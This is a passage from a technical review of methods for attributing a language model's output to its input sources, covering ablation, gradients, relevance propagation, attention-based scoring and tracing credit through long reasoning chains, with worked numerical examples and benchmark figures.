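| ContextCite | A random half each time | 32 in the Antarctica example |
| C-LIME | A few sentences at a time | About 490 to 980 |

The evidence is mixed on whether ablations that stay close to the original input give better scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite earlier work in which they did. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared keeping a random half of the sources with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by giving most weight to ablations that keep nearly all or nearly none of the sources. They found more influential sentences with the random halves, especially when there were few ablations.

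Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on eight combinations of model and dataset. They deleted the highest-scored text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change in output. C-LIME and L-SHAP beat PartitionSHAP, an existing tool based on Shapley values, in seven of the eight combinations, and leave-one-out was close behind. On news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, the areas were 13.8 for L-SHAP, 13.6 for C-LIME, 13.1 for leave-one-out and 9.4 for PartitionSHAP. A reviewer with a limited budget therefore has good reason to try leave-one-out first, provided she also checks for repeated information.

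The 88 practitioners in their survey thought C-LIME explained the model significantly better than L-SHAP did, although the two had performed about equally in these tests. The survey used ten examples from DistilBART and measured plausibility. Participants preferred scores for a mixture of sentences and phrases to scores for sentences alone by 56% to 44%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

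### When the model returns only text

All of these calculations need the log-probability of an existing response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that this is easy to get when the analyst runs the model herself. Access through a company's interface varies. The interface that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used for Llama-3 returned only text, and they could not reliably get log-probabilities from DeepSeek-V3, even though that model's weights are public.

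To rescore the old reply, the reviewer needs log-probabilities for text that she supplies, not only for newly generated tokens. She therefore has to check whether the provider offers them for the exact model she is examining.

Someone who can get only text from the model has to generate new answers and compare them with the old one. One measure MExGen uses for this is BERTScore, which compares two texts using a small language model's representations of their words. In one test, source rankings based on BERTScore had a correlation of 0.58 with rankings based on log-probability, and in another only 0.39.

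General similarity is a poor measure for the reviewer's question, because "Operating profit was 3.6 million" and "Operating profit was 4.1 million" are nearly the same sentence and differ only in the figure she cares about. She would do better to check whether each new answer still contains 3.6 million. Estimating the probability that it does takes many answers per deletion. With 100 answers and a true probability of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04, but testing each of 1,000 sentences would take 100,000 answers.

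Asking the model which sentences it used takes less compute but is less reliable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rank the parts of its input by importance. On one set of news articles, its ranking gave an area of 10.5, compared with 12.7 for C-LIME. On another set, the areas were 13.5 and 14.1.

#### Finding a subset that gives the same answer

An analyst can also look for a small part of the text that is enough to produce the answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) calls a set of sentences a verifiable provenance if the same model gives an equivalent answer when asked the same question about those sentences alone. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a database of police use-of-force records, journalists have to check officers' names that a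 model has extracted from more than 1.5 million pages.

The obvious way to find a minimal set is to delete one sentence, ask the question again, leave the sentence out if the answer is the same, and repeat until no more sentences can be removed without changing the answer. On documents averaging 9,000 tokens, this took Lin and colleagues more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question. Their system, BLIP, first quickly cuts the text to a small set that still gives the same answer, for instance by ranking passages by relevance, and then trims that set until it is minimal. They report that the whole process costs about as much as asking the original question.

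Other ways of choosing supporting text often failed this test. When Lin and colleagues asked three models to list the sentences behind their answers, the listed sentences reproduced the answer in 53% to 74% of cases on average. Retrieving the most relevant 10% of the text reproduced it in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. BLIP always passes because it checks each set before returning it, but the check's reliability depends on how well the answers are compared. For free text, another model judges whether two answers are equivalent, and such judges were right about 94% of the time on 2,000 test pairs. An exact match is safer for a figure like 3.6 million.

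In the two-source example, BLIP would return both sources if the model needs both. If either is enough, it would return just one and not indicate that the other exists, though an extended version can return several minimal sets. If the model can answer from its training alone, the minimal set could be empty. The result shows which text is enough to produce the answer, but the model may have used something else when it had the whole document.

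#### Training a substitute

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated queries by training two separate networks. The first, a surrogate, is trained on prompts and responses from the model being explained. It learns to tell real pairs from mismatched ones, including mismatched fragments of prompts and responses. The surrogate then guides the training of the second network, the interpreter, which picks out the prompt sentences that seem to have influenced a chosen sentence of the response. After training, the interpreter needs no further access to the original model.

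The training takes 20,000 queries. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with a text-only version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so their method uses fewer queries overall after 20 prompts. But their prompts have only about 15 sentences. At C-LIME's five to ten ablations per source, a prompt of that length would need 75 to 150 queries, and their method would use fewer overall only after about 130 to 270 prompts.

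The saving also comes with lower accuracy. Rezaee and colleagues had models write biographies from lists of facts. They tested how much better a model preserved a chosen sentence when it saw only the selected facts than when it saw only the others. When they measured this by whether the new text implied the sentence, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.108 with their trained interpreter and 0.131 with text-only LIME. When they used the sentence's log-probability, the gaps were 0.124 and 0.421, respectively. LIME did better in all six comparisons, across two models and three measures. The trained interpreter could be useful for sorting large numbers of responses from one model, but for a single disputed answer the reviewer is better off making the deletions herself.

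### Text unlike anything the model normally reads

As Sun warned, the model may react to the damage a deletion does to the text as well as to the missing information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence removes the fact that Charlie lives in New York, but it also makes "He" refer to John, so the text now falsely says that John sometimes visits San Francisco.

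The problem is worse for single words. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) point out that blurring or covering part of an image can leave the rest recognisable, while even a small change to a text can produce something far from the model's usual input. Their method leaves the words in place and adds random noise to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. They find the most noise they can add to each token without changing the model's prediction, apply the smallest of these amounts to every token in turn, and score each token by how much the answer's probability falls.

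On a biography-writing task, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' method scored an average of 5.58 on a measure where zero is no better than random. Covering up parts of the input averaged 3.67, and LIME averaged 1.54. The measure blanks out portions of the tokens' internal numbers, so it may favour a method that alters those same numbers. Their method also needs access to the model's internals, which rules it out for most commercial models.

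Replacing words with plausible alternatives needs no such access. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) uses a second language model, RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in missing words. It starts with random scores, replaces a random 30% of the tokens with RoBERTa's suggestions, and measures how far the probability of the target token falls. If the probability falls, it raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the scores of the others. It repeats this until it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and the model being explained still ranks the target among its three most likely next tokens.

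ReAGent did better than seven other methods in more than half of the comparisons that Zhao and Shan made on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. But their tests don't show that using plausible words as replacements gave it the advantage, since random words scored better on one of their two measures for all six models and on the other for four. Plausible words clearly saved time. The method needed an average of 108 to 364 rounds with them, depending on the model, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 with random words. Leave-one-out would still need only about 50 passes for a 50-token prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried filling gaps with a language model's suggestions, and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

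Plausible replacements also have a weakness, because they still carry information. If the second model produces the original word, the input stays the same and the word looks unimportant. If the second model changes "2025" to "2024" in the reviewer's question, the model being explained answers a different question.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* deals with the choice of replacement by averaging over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely the model considers each one in that position:

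score(t) = log p(y | x) − log Σ p(y | x with t′ in place of t) × p(t′ | the rest of x)

Suppose "2025" and "2024" are the only likely years in the question, with a probability of 0.5 each, and the reply "3.6 million" has a probability of 0.8 for 2025 and 0.98 for 2024. The average is 0.89, so "2025" scores ln(0.8 / 0.89), or −0.11. The negative score means other words in that position would, on average, have made the reply more likely. This is expected because 3.6 million is the right answer for 2024.

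The paper used a negative score to fix a prompt. A small Llama model gave a muddled reply to a question about a text labelled "Passage", and part of that label had a negative score. Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a clear, correct answer. The experiments covered only seven prompts and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The full sum has a term for every token in the vocabulary, so calculating it for a long report takes a lot of computation.

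None of these replacements has proved reliably better than deletion, which is also the easiest to run. The reviewer can start by deleting whole sentences, which leaves the rest grammatical. She can then retest the few highest-scoring sources by replacing each with a neutral placeholder and with a plausible alternative, such as "Results for 2025" in place of "Results for 2024". If a source matters only when she deletes it, its apparent influence may come from the odd text left behind.

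## Computing influence from gradients, relevance and attention

Ablation methods run the model many times on altered text. A reviewer who runs the model on her own computers can instead estimate influence from the model's internal calculations, often with only one extra pass. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the reply's score is to each token. Relevance propagation works backwards through the model to divide the score among the tokens. Attention methods use the weights the model applied when combining information from earlier tokens. All three kinds of method need values from inside the model, which companies selling access to closed models generally don't release.

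### Gradients

A model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that represents the token. A gradient method starts from the embeddings of the whole input and one output score, such as the logit of "3" in the wrong profit figure. For every number in every embedding, it computes the gradient, the rate at which the output score would change if that number rose slightly. A single backward pass computes all these rates. It works back from the output score through the model layer by layer, combining the rates of change of each step.

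The backward pass can be quicker than the forward pass that computes the logits. In one example in *Jacobian Scopes*, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds. The backward pass was quicker because the software skipped the gradients for the model's parameters, which are only needed in training. One backward pass can also cover a whole response, since the gradient of the summed log-probability is the sum of the gradients of each token's log-probability. For her contrastive question, the reviewer can start the backward pass from the logit of "3" minus the logit of "4".

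The analyst then has to reduce each token's list of gradients to a single score. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, 2 and −1, with gradients of 0.5 and 0.3. One option is the length of the gradient, √(0.5² + 0.3²), or 0.58, which measures sensitivity and has no sign. The other is gradient times input, which multiplies each number by its gradient and adds the results: 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.3 = 0.7. This score can be positive or negative, and it estimates how far the output score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradients stayed constant.

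Gradients usually don't solve the problem that leave-one-out has with redundant sources. In the earlier example, where either of two sources is enough to support an answer, slightly weakening one source changes nothing, so both gradients are zero. Gradient times input then gives both sources a score of zero, as leave-one-out does.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the 2017 method behind Nguyen's measurements, deals with this by taking gradients all the way from a baseline to the real input. With x for the real input, b for the baseline and f for the output score, the score of the i-th number is

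Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. The integral is the average gradient along that line. A token's score is the sum of Aᵢ over the numbers in its embedding.

To keep the arithmetic small, let each of the two sources be a single number, 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the answer's probability be

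f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1 + 0.8 × (x₁ + x₂ or 1, whichever is smaller)

This gives 0.9 with one source or both, and 0.1 with neither. On the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each source is 0.8 during the first half, while x₁ + x₂ is still below 1, and zero during the second half. The average is 0.4, so each source scores 0.4, the same as its Shapley value. The scores add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1, as completeness requires:

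Σ Aᵢ = f(x) − f(b)

Software can't measure the gradient at every point, so it samples the gradient in steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. With five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradient is 0.8 at two of the five points. Each source then scores 0.32, and the total of 0.64 is 20% short of the change. With 25 steps, the shortfall is 4%. This shortfall is called the completeness residual, and an analyst can always compute it from just the scores and the model's output on the two inputs.

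The points along the line don't correspond to real text, since no word lies halfway between a blank embedding and the embedding of "profit". Nguyen cites two variants that follow other paths and get different scores.

#### When the model changes its route

More steps don't always reduce the residual. Many large models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain separate blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router can switch a token from one expert to another. If a switch makes the logit jump from 3 to 5, the gradients on either side don't include the jump, so the attribution scores miss that increase of 2 however many steps the software takes.

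Nguyen measured this on 60 questions with the OLMoE model. When the router selected experts again at each step, the median residual was 56% of the change in score at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. When the software reused the experts selected for the real input, the residual fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Reusing the experts gave a smaller residual for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 at 200. Smaller trials on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral also had large, erratic residuals when the router selected experts again at each step. A programming error is unlikely, because the same code gave almost exactly the right scores on a simple linear model.

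A reviewer who uses a model of this kind therefore can't assume that a score of 1 out of a total change of 4 accounts for a quarter of the effect. She should freeze the routing and report the residual beside the scores. With the routing frozen, the scores leave out any influence a word had by changing which experts the model used.

The ranking may still be useful when the total is wrong. In Nguyen's deletion tests on the same model, removing the highest-scored tokens first did more damage than removing tokens in random order for 91% of the targets. The size of the residual was only weakly related to how well the ranking did. A small residual doesn't guarantee useful scores either. Nguyen cites a 2024 theorem showing that complete, linear methods can do no better than guessing on some tasks.

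#### Whether the extra steps help

Test results conflict on whether Integrated Gradients is worth the extra computation. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) blanked out the highest-scored tokens and, separately, all the others, and subtracted one result from the other. A good method scores high because its top tokens are both needed and nearly sufficient. With Llama-3.1-8B answering questions about a supplied paragraph, Integrated Gradients scored 61.6, gradient times input 29.2, randomly assigned token scores 1.8, and the length of the gradient −3.3.

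In *Jacobian Scopes*, however, gradient times input beat Integrated Gradients with 20 steps in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset and lost in three. The reviewer can run gradient times input first, since it takes far less computation, and then compare both methods on a few of her own cases with a deletion test.

### Passing credit back through the model

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the logit of the target token into contributions from the numbers in the model's last layer. It then passes each contribution back, layer by layer, until all of it reaches the input tokens. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the contributions in every layer add up to the logit, which is called the conservation principle.

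In the simplest kind of layer, each output zⱼ is a weighted sum of the inputs xᵢ, with weights wᵢⱼ. Each input receives credit R in proportion to what it added:

Rᵢ = Σ Rⱼ × xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

The sum runs over the outputs j, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose an output of 6 comes from two inputs that contributed 8 and −2, and there are 3 units of credit to distribute between them. The first input gets 3 × 8/6, or 4, and the second gets 3 × (−2)/6, or −1. The total is still 3, and the negative share shows that the second input lowered the output.

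Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, also contain steps that aren't weighted sums. In each layer, several attention heads collect information from earlier tokens. Each head uses the softmax formula to give every earlier token an attention weight, so that the weights add up to 1. It then multiplies each token's value vector, the content it can pass on, by that token's weight and adds the results. Other parts of the layer rescale the numbers and process each position separately.

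*XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that attention heads and a rescaling step, LayerNorm, were the main reasons for unreliable gradient explanations. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the credit through the value vectors. This ignores how the text determined the weights. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore added rules for passing credit through the attention weights as well:

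- A step with one input and one output, such as an activation function, passes all its credit straight back, and so does a rescaling step.
- Where an attention weight multiplies a value, each receives half the credit.
- The softmax step passes back Rᵢ = xᵢ × (rᵢ − sᵢ × Σ rⱼ), where xᵢ is its input, sᵢ its output and r the incoming credit. Part of the credit can go to a constant term rather than to any token, so the token scores need not add up exactly to the logit.

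Each target needs only one backward pass because the forward pass already computes every value these rules use. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the procedure as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, so it runs much like gradient times input, with different rules at certain steps. A lower-memory version needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is. Achtibat and colleagues provide the LXT software library, which includes an example for Llama models.

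Achtibat and colleagues tested the method by replacing tokens, first from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and measuring the area between the two curves. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, AttnLRP scored 10.9, CP-LRP 7.9, Integrated Gradients 4.1 and gradient times input 0.2.

AttnLRP was also tested on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. AttnLRP's top token fell within the marked correct answer for 96% of the questions, compared with 68% for Integrated Gradients and 50% for CP-LRP. This tests plausibility, since it assumes that the model relied on the marked words. But AttnLRP does have an advantage on mixture-of-experts models. It uses only the calculation for the real input, so the router never switches experts during the attribution.

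#### What the credit depends on

When a model multiplies several numbers, the rule that splits credit in half gives them different credit depending on the order of the steps, even though the function and the answer stay the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the model multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives 12 units of credit to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If the model multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives all three numbers a score of 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

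You et al. then compared the methods with leave-one-out on BERT, an older model they had trained to classify film reviews. On a set of short texts, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and about zero for Integrated Gradients. They attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement to the softmax rule. On longer reviews, the two LRP versions were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

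However, low agreement with leave-one-out isn't necessarily a fault. When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively, as in a deletion test, AttnLRP's ranking did slightly better than leave-one-out's on the short texts (0.83 to 0.78) and about twice as well on the longer reviews (6.36 to 3.14). The gap may be larger on long reviews because they tend to repeat their verdict, and leave-one-out misses repeated information.

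*Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP rules for transformers, including AttnLRP's, ignore the numbers that encode each token's position. This breaks conservation and leaves out the influence of word order and structure.

### Why raw attention weights are unreliable

Attention weights are convenient to use as attribution scores because the model already computes them. The simplest method averages them over all heads and layers. Another method, attention rollout, multiplies the weights of successive layers to follow information from the input to the output.

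*Attention is not Explanation*, a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, challenged this use of attention. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that they could often change the weights substantially without much effect on the output. The same year, Serrano and Smith found that the size of a weight helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted this better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to the criticism by clarifying when attention weights can be informative.

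Attention affects what a model writes. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave a model a text with three conflicting passwords. The model favoured the first. When they increased its attention to the second, the probability of that password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed.

But a large weight doesn't mean a large effect. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. Attention-only methods ignore this difference, as well as everything that happens outside the attention heads. The weights are also the same for every candidate next token, so they can't show why the model wrote "3" and not "4".

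#### Tokens that absorb attention

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention but carry no content. The usual example is the start marker, which also received much of the credit in Nguyen's measurement. A head's weights must add up to 1, so even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and it often goes to the start marker. If the marker gets 70% of the weight and a sentence gets 6%, the sentence looks minor, even though it has a fifth of the remaining 30%.

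Gradient methods have the same problem. Nguyen's measurement used Integrated Gradients, and *Jacobian Scopes* attributes some high scores for early tokens to attention sinks. The reviewer's record already keeps the template tokens fixed. For methods that score every token, she can leave the template tokens out of the totals and report how much attribution they received.

Results for raw attention vary widely. In tests by Achtibat and colleagues, rollout scored −3.5 on Wikipedia text, well below random. In tests by Jantsch and colleagues, averaging the attention weights scored 72.4 on questions about a paragraph, ahead of Integrated Gradients and close to their own method's 74.8. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaging worked for some models but performed poorly for others. Anyone using raw attention therefore needs to test it on their model first.

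### AT2: learning which attention heads to use

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry introduced in 2025, starts from the observation that heads do different jobs. In one of their examples, a model answers a question about the lengths of a footballer's field goals. One head put most of its attention on the three distances in the text, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. AT2 therefore gives each head h its own weight θₕ, and scores a source s by

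score(s) = Σ θₕ × aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that the head pays to the source, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response.

Suppose a model has two heads. The first gives 0.30 of its attention to the sentence on page 12 and 0.01 to the start marker. The second gives 0.05 to the sentence and 0.90 to the marker. A plain average ranks the marker first, with a score of 0.455 against 0.175 for the sentence. If AT2 has learned weights of 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the sentence scores 0.605 and the marker 0.11.

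AT2 learns the head weights from ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 example responses and ran 32 random ablations for each one, as ContextCite does. They then fitted the head weights so that the summed scores of the remaining sources followed the response's measured log-odds as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once for each model.

"Learning to Attribute with Attention" compared AT2 with ContextCite's surrogates on 400 examples from each of several datasets, measuring the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 did about as well as surrogates that used many ablations, and it consistently beat both average attention and the length of the gradient. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Training on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself, so the reviewer wouldn't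 need to collect thousands of questions about annual reports.

Once trained, AT2 scores a response in less than half the time of one forward pass, even if it has to recompute the attention weights. Ablation methods need at least 32 passes for similar accuracy. AT2 therefore saves enough compute to make up for its training after about 2,000 responses, or ten days at 200 responses a day. For a single complaint, or a model that the company replaces every week, ablation takes less compute.

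AT2 can still credit the wrong text in long inputs. Zhang and colleagues hid a made-up password in irrelevant text, asked the model for it, and added up the credit given to the instructions, the password sentence and the question. They tested seven methods, including AT2, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Even in the shortest texts, over half the credit went to irrelevant tokens, often common words such as "the" or punctuation marks. That share grew with length and passed 90% in prompts of 10,000 tokens.

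This measure penalizes long texts, because many tiny scores can add up to a large share. If 100 relevant tokens score 50 each and 9,900 irrelevant ones score 1 each, the relevant tokens receive only 34% of the credit, even though they all rank above the irrelevant ones. The reviewer should therefore check the highest-scored passages by deleting them rather than rely on percentages of the total.

### Two recent extensions

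Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three measurements to catch effects that gradients miss:

score = attention flow × (β × curvature + γ × masking effect)

The attention flow traces attention through the layers to the target token and accounts for the size of the value vectors. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes, so it can be large where the gradient is zero. The masking effect is the change in the model's next-token probability distribution when a token is masked. Pramanik and colleagues set both β and γ to 0.5. All three parts are zero or positive, so the scores can't show that a source made the answer less likely.

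In tests that alter the input according to the scores and measure how far the output shifts, HETA did far better than nine other methods. On one dataset with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, it scored 10.3 and the next best method scored 2.05. A second test measures the credit on the relevant half of a text minus the credit on an irrelevant half. All credit adds up to 1, so this difference can't exceed 1, but the paper reports scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA. These numbers are either on some other scale or contain an error.

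HETA is also slow. It masks every token in turn, so it needs at least as many passes as leave-one-out, plus more computation to estimate curvature. Pramanik and colleagues reduce the computation with approximations, such as working in windows of 512 tokens, but still report high running time and memory use on long texts.

*Jacobian Scopes* uses a single backward pass and changes which quantity the gradient is taken of. Its Semantic Scope measures how sensitive the target token's logit is to each input token. The Fisher Scope measures how much each input token could change the whole set of next-token probabilities, which suits a translation with several good wordings. The Temperature Scope measures how much each input token affects the model's confidence. All three scores are gradient lengths, so they have no sign.

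The paper tested them on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets, by blanking out the highest-scored 5% to 20% of tokens. The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, though often by a small margin. For example, with the smallest Llama model on one dataset, the average drop was 1.32 for the Fisher Scope and 1.28 for gradient times input. Of the other two comparisons, one was inconclusive. In the other, translation with Gemma-3 4B, Integrated Gradients did better than the best Scope, possibly because of how that model alternates between short-range and long-range attention.

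The Fisher and Temperature Scopes did well even though they don't use the target token. This is useful when no single next word is right, but it doesn't suit the reviewer's question because neither method can separate the reasons for "3" from the reasons for "4".

The table below gives the cost of explaining one target in a response that the model has already written.

| Method | Access needed | Passes per response | Sign | Known failures |
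|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | Weights and a backward pass | 1 forward, 1 backward | Unsigned | Close to random in some tests; zero where a small change has no effect |
| Gradient times input | Weights and a backward pass | 1 forward, 1 backward | Signed | Noisy in deep models; zero where a small change has no effect |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights and a backward pass | 1 forward and 1 backward per step, for example 20 to 200 steps | Signed | Depends on the baseline and path; totals unreliable when expert routing changes |
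| AttnLRP | Weights and special backward rules for each type of layer | 1 forward, 1 backward | Signed | Depends on the order of multiplications; ignores position encoding |
| Average attention or rollout | Attention weights | None if the software saved the weights, otherwise 1 forward | Unsigned | Same scores for every possible next token; attention sinks; quality varies by model |
| AT2 | Attention weights, plus ablations for training | Less than half a forward pass, after about 64,000 passes of training | Signed | Needs new training for each model; credits irrelevant words in long inputs |
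| HETA | Weights, attention weights and second derivatives | At least 1 forward per input token, plus curvature estimates | Unsigned | Slow and memory-intensive on long texts |
| Jacobian Scopes | Weights and a backward pass | 1 forward, 1 backward | Unsigned | Measures only small changes; two of the three versions ignore the target token |

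## Attributing long reasoning and multi-turn responses

The examples so far have used short replies. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens, and agents also call tools and read the results. By the time such a model writes "3.6 million", it has generated much of the text in its context itself.

Long outputs make attribution slower. One backward pass can explain the total log-probability of a response, but tracing how each step of the reasoning led to the next requires separate scores for each step. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, estimate the work as M × N for M target tokens in a text of N tokens. Explaining a 5,000-token chain of reasoning therefore takes 500 times as much work as explaining a 10-token answer in the same text.

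The model's intermediate text also receives credit that should pass back to the prompt. Pan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, a puzzle that required following variables through a text. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the prompt's share of the credit fell from 19% to 7%. The share of relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to 9%, even though the ranking excluded the model's own tokens. This was a single example, but other models should behave similarly because a model's next token usually depends most directly on what it has just written.

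### Following credit through the reasoning

Suppose the assistant reads a sentence on page 12, writes "The report gives operating profit as 3.6 million" in its reasoning, and then answers "3.6 million". Deleting the sentence on page 12 barely changes the probability of the answer, because the model can copy the figure from its own reasoning. Direct attribution therefore gives nearly all the credit to the reasoning sentence, and concluding from this that page 12 didn't matter would be the self-attribution fallacy.

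To recover the influence of page 12, the reviewer also attributes the reasoning sentence and multiplies the two links. Suppose the credit for each step adds up to 1:

| Source | Credit for the reasoning sentence | Direct credit for the answer | Credit for the answer after tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence on page 12 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.67 |
| User's question | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.24 |
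| Rest of the report | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 |
| Reasoning sentence | – | 0.90 | 0, because its credit has passed back |

Page 12 goes from 4% of the credit to 67%.

Multiplying assumes that the answer uses the same information from the reasoning that the reasoning took from the source. If the reasoning sentence had taken the company's name from page 1 and the figure from page 12, page 1 would get some of the credit for the figure too. To check, the reviewer can delete each source in turn and have the assistant write new reasoning, because it could still copy the figure from the old reasoning.

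She could instead explain the reasoning and the answer together. If deleting the sentence on page 12 lowers the log-probability of the reasoning by 3.0 and that of the answer by 0.05, the sentence scores 3.05 for the whole response, and she doesn't need to multiply anything. But an instruction to write in full sentences could also score highly, even though it had nothing to do with the figure.

Both approaches trace influence through the written reasoning, and whether that text reflects the model's reasons is a separate question.

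### CAGE: adding up every path

When there are many reasoning sentences, credit can reach the answer by many paths. Chase Walker and Rickard Ewetz add up the credit from all of them in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (December 2025). Their framework, CAGE, runs an ordinary attribution method on each generated sentence, sets negative scores to zero, and divides the others by their total so that the credit for each sentence adds up to 1. The result is an attribution graph, with weighted links from earlier sentences to later ones.

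If A(t, s) is the direct link from prompt sentence s to generated sentence t, the total influence of s on t is

total(t, s) = A(t, s) + Σ A(t, i) × total(i, s)

where the sum runs over the generated sentences i that come before t. The calculation starts with the first generated sentence and works forward. With one reasoning sentence, it gives the 0.67 in the table.

Without the two rules about negative scores and totals, credit can grow or change sign as it passes along a path. For example, three links in a row that each score 2 would multiply to 8. But if negative scores are dropped, a line in the report that made the wrong figure less likely would score zero, and the reviewer couldn't tell it apart from an irrelevant line.

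Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with adding up the direct links from the prompt. They used five attribution methods, four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and three datasets. Their main measure was the deletion score, the area under the curve of the response's probability in a deletion test, where lower is better. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons on this and a related measure, with average improvements of 11% to 16%.

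They also mixed irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured what percentage of the relevant sentences got between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. With leave-one-out scores on Llama 3 8B, the average percentage rose from 26% to 44%, so more than half still fell outside that range. The measure assumes the model relied about equally on every relevant sentence, which may not be true.

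A single round of leave-one-out deletions can supply all the links. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete each prompt sentence and each reasoning step once and measure how the average log-probability per token changes in every later step. They then fit a linear model to the changes. For a 1,000-sentence report and a response with 50 reasoning steps, this takes about 1,050 passes, while repeating the deletions for each step would take more than 50,000. The reviewer can use the links between steps to find where the wrong figure first entered the reasoning.

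Wei and colleagues tested their method, AttriCoT, on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In deletion tests like those used for CAGE, on a set of maths word problems, AttriCoT beat an earlier masking method by up to 15% to 30%, depending on the model, and beat asking a model for the scores by 70% to 165%.

### FlashTrace: many target tokens in one pass

A thousand passes is still a lot for one response. FlashTrace (Pan et al., ICML 2026) explains a whole span of tokens together, using values from a single forward pass.

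An attention head passes a source token's value vector to each target token, multiplied by an attention weight. Only the weight differs between targets, so FlashTrace saves time by adding up the weights first and multiplying the vector once. For example, if three target tokens give a source weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the source's value vector is (2, 1), its total contribution to the three is 0.6 × (2, 1), or (1.2, 0.6).

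FlashTrace then measures how much smaller the target's combined vector would be without that contribution, where size is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. If the combined vector is (3, −1), its size is 4. Without the source's contribution, it is (1.8, −1.6), with a size of 3.4, so the source scores 0.6. The method does this for every head and layer, then rescales the scores and adds them.

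FlashTrace passes credit back through the reasoning by repeating the calculation with the reasoning tokens as the target, weighting each one by the credit it has just received. In the three-step example, the reasoning sentence first gets 0.90, and the repeat divides this among the sources in the prompt. Pan and colleagues normally use one repeat, or hop, so credit that moves from a late reasoning sentence to an earlier one never reaches the prompt.

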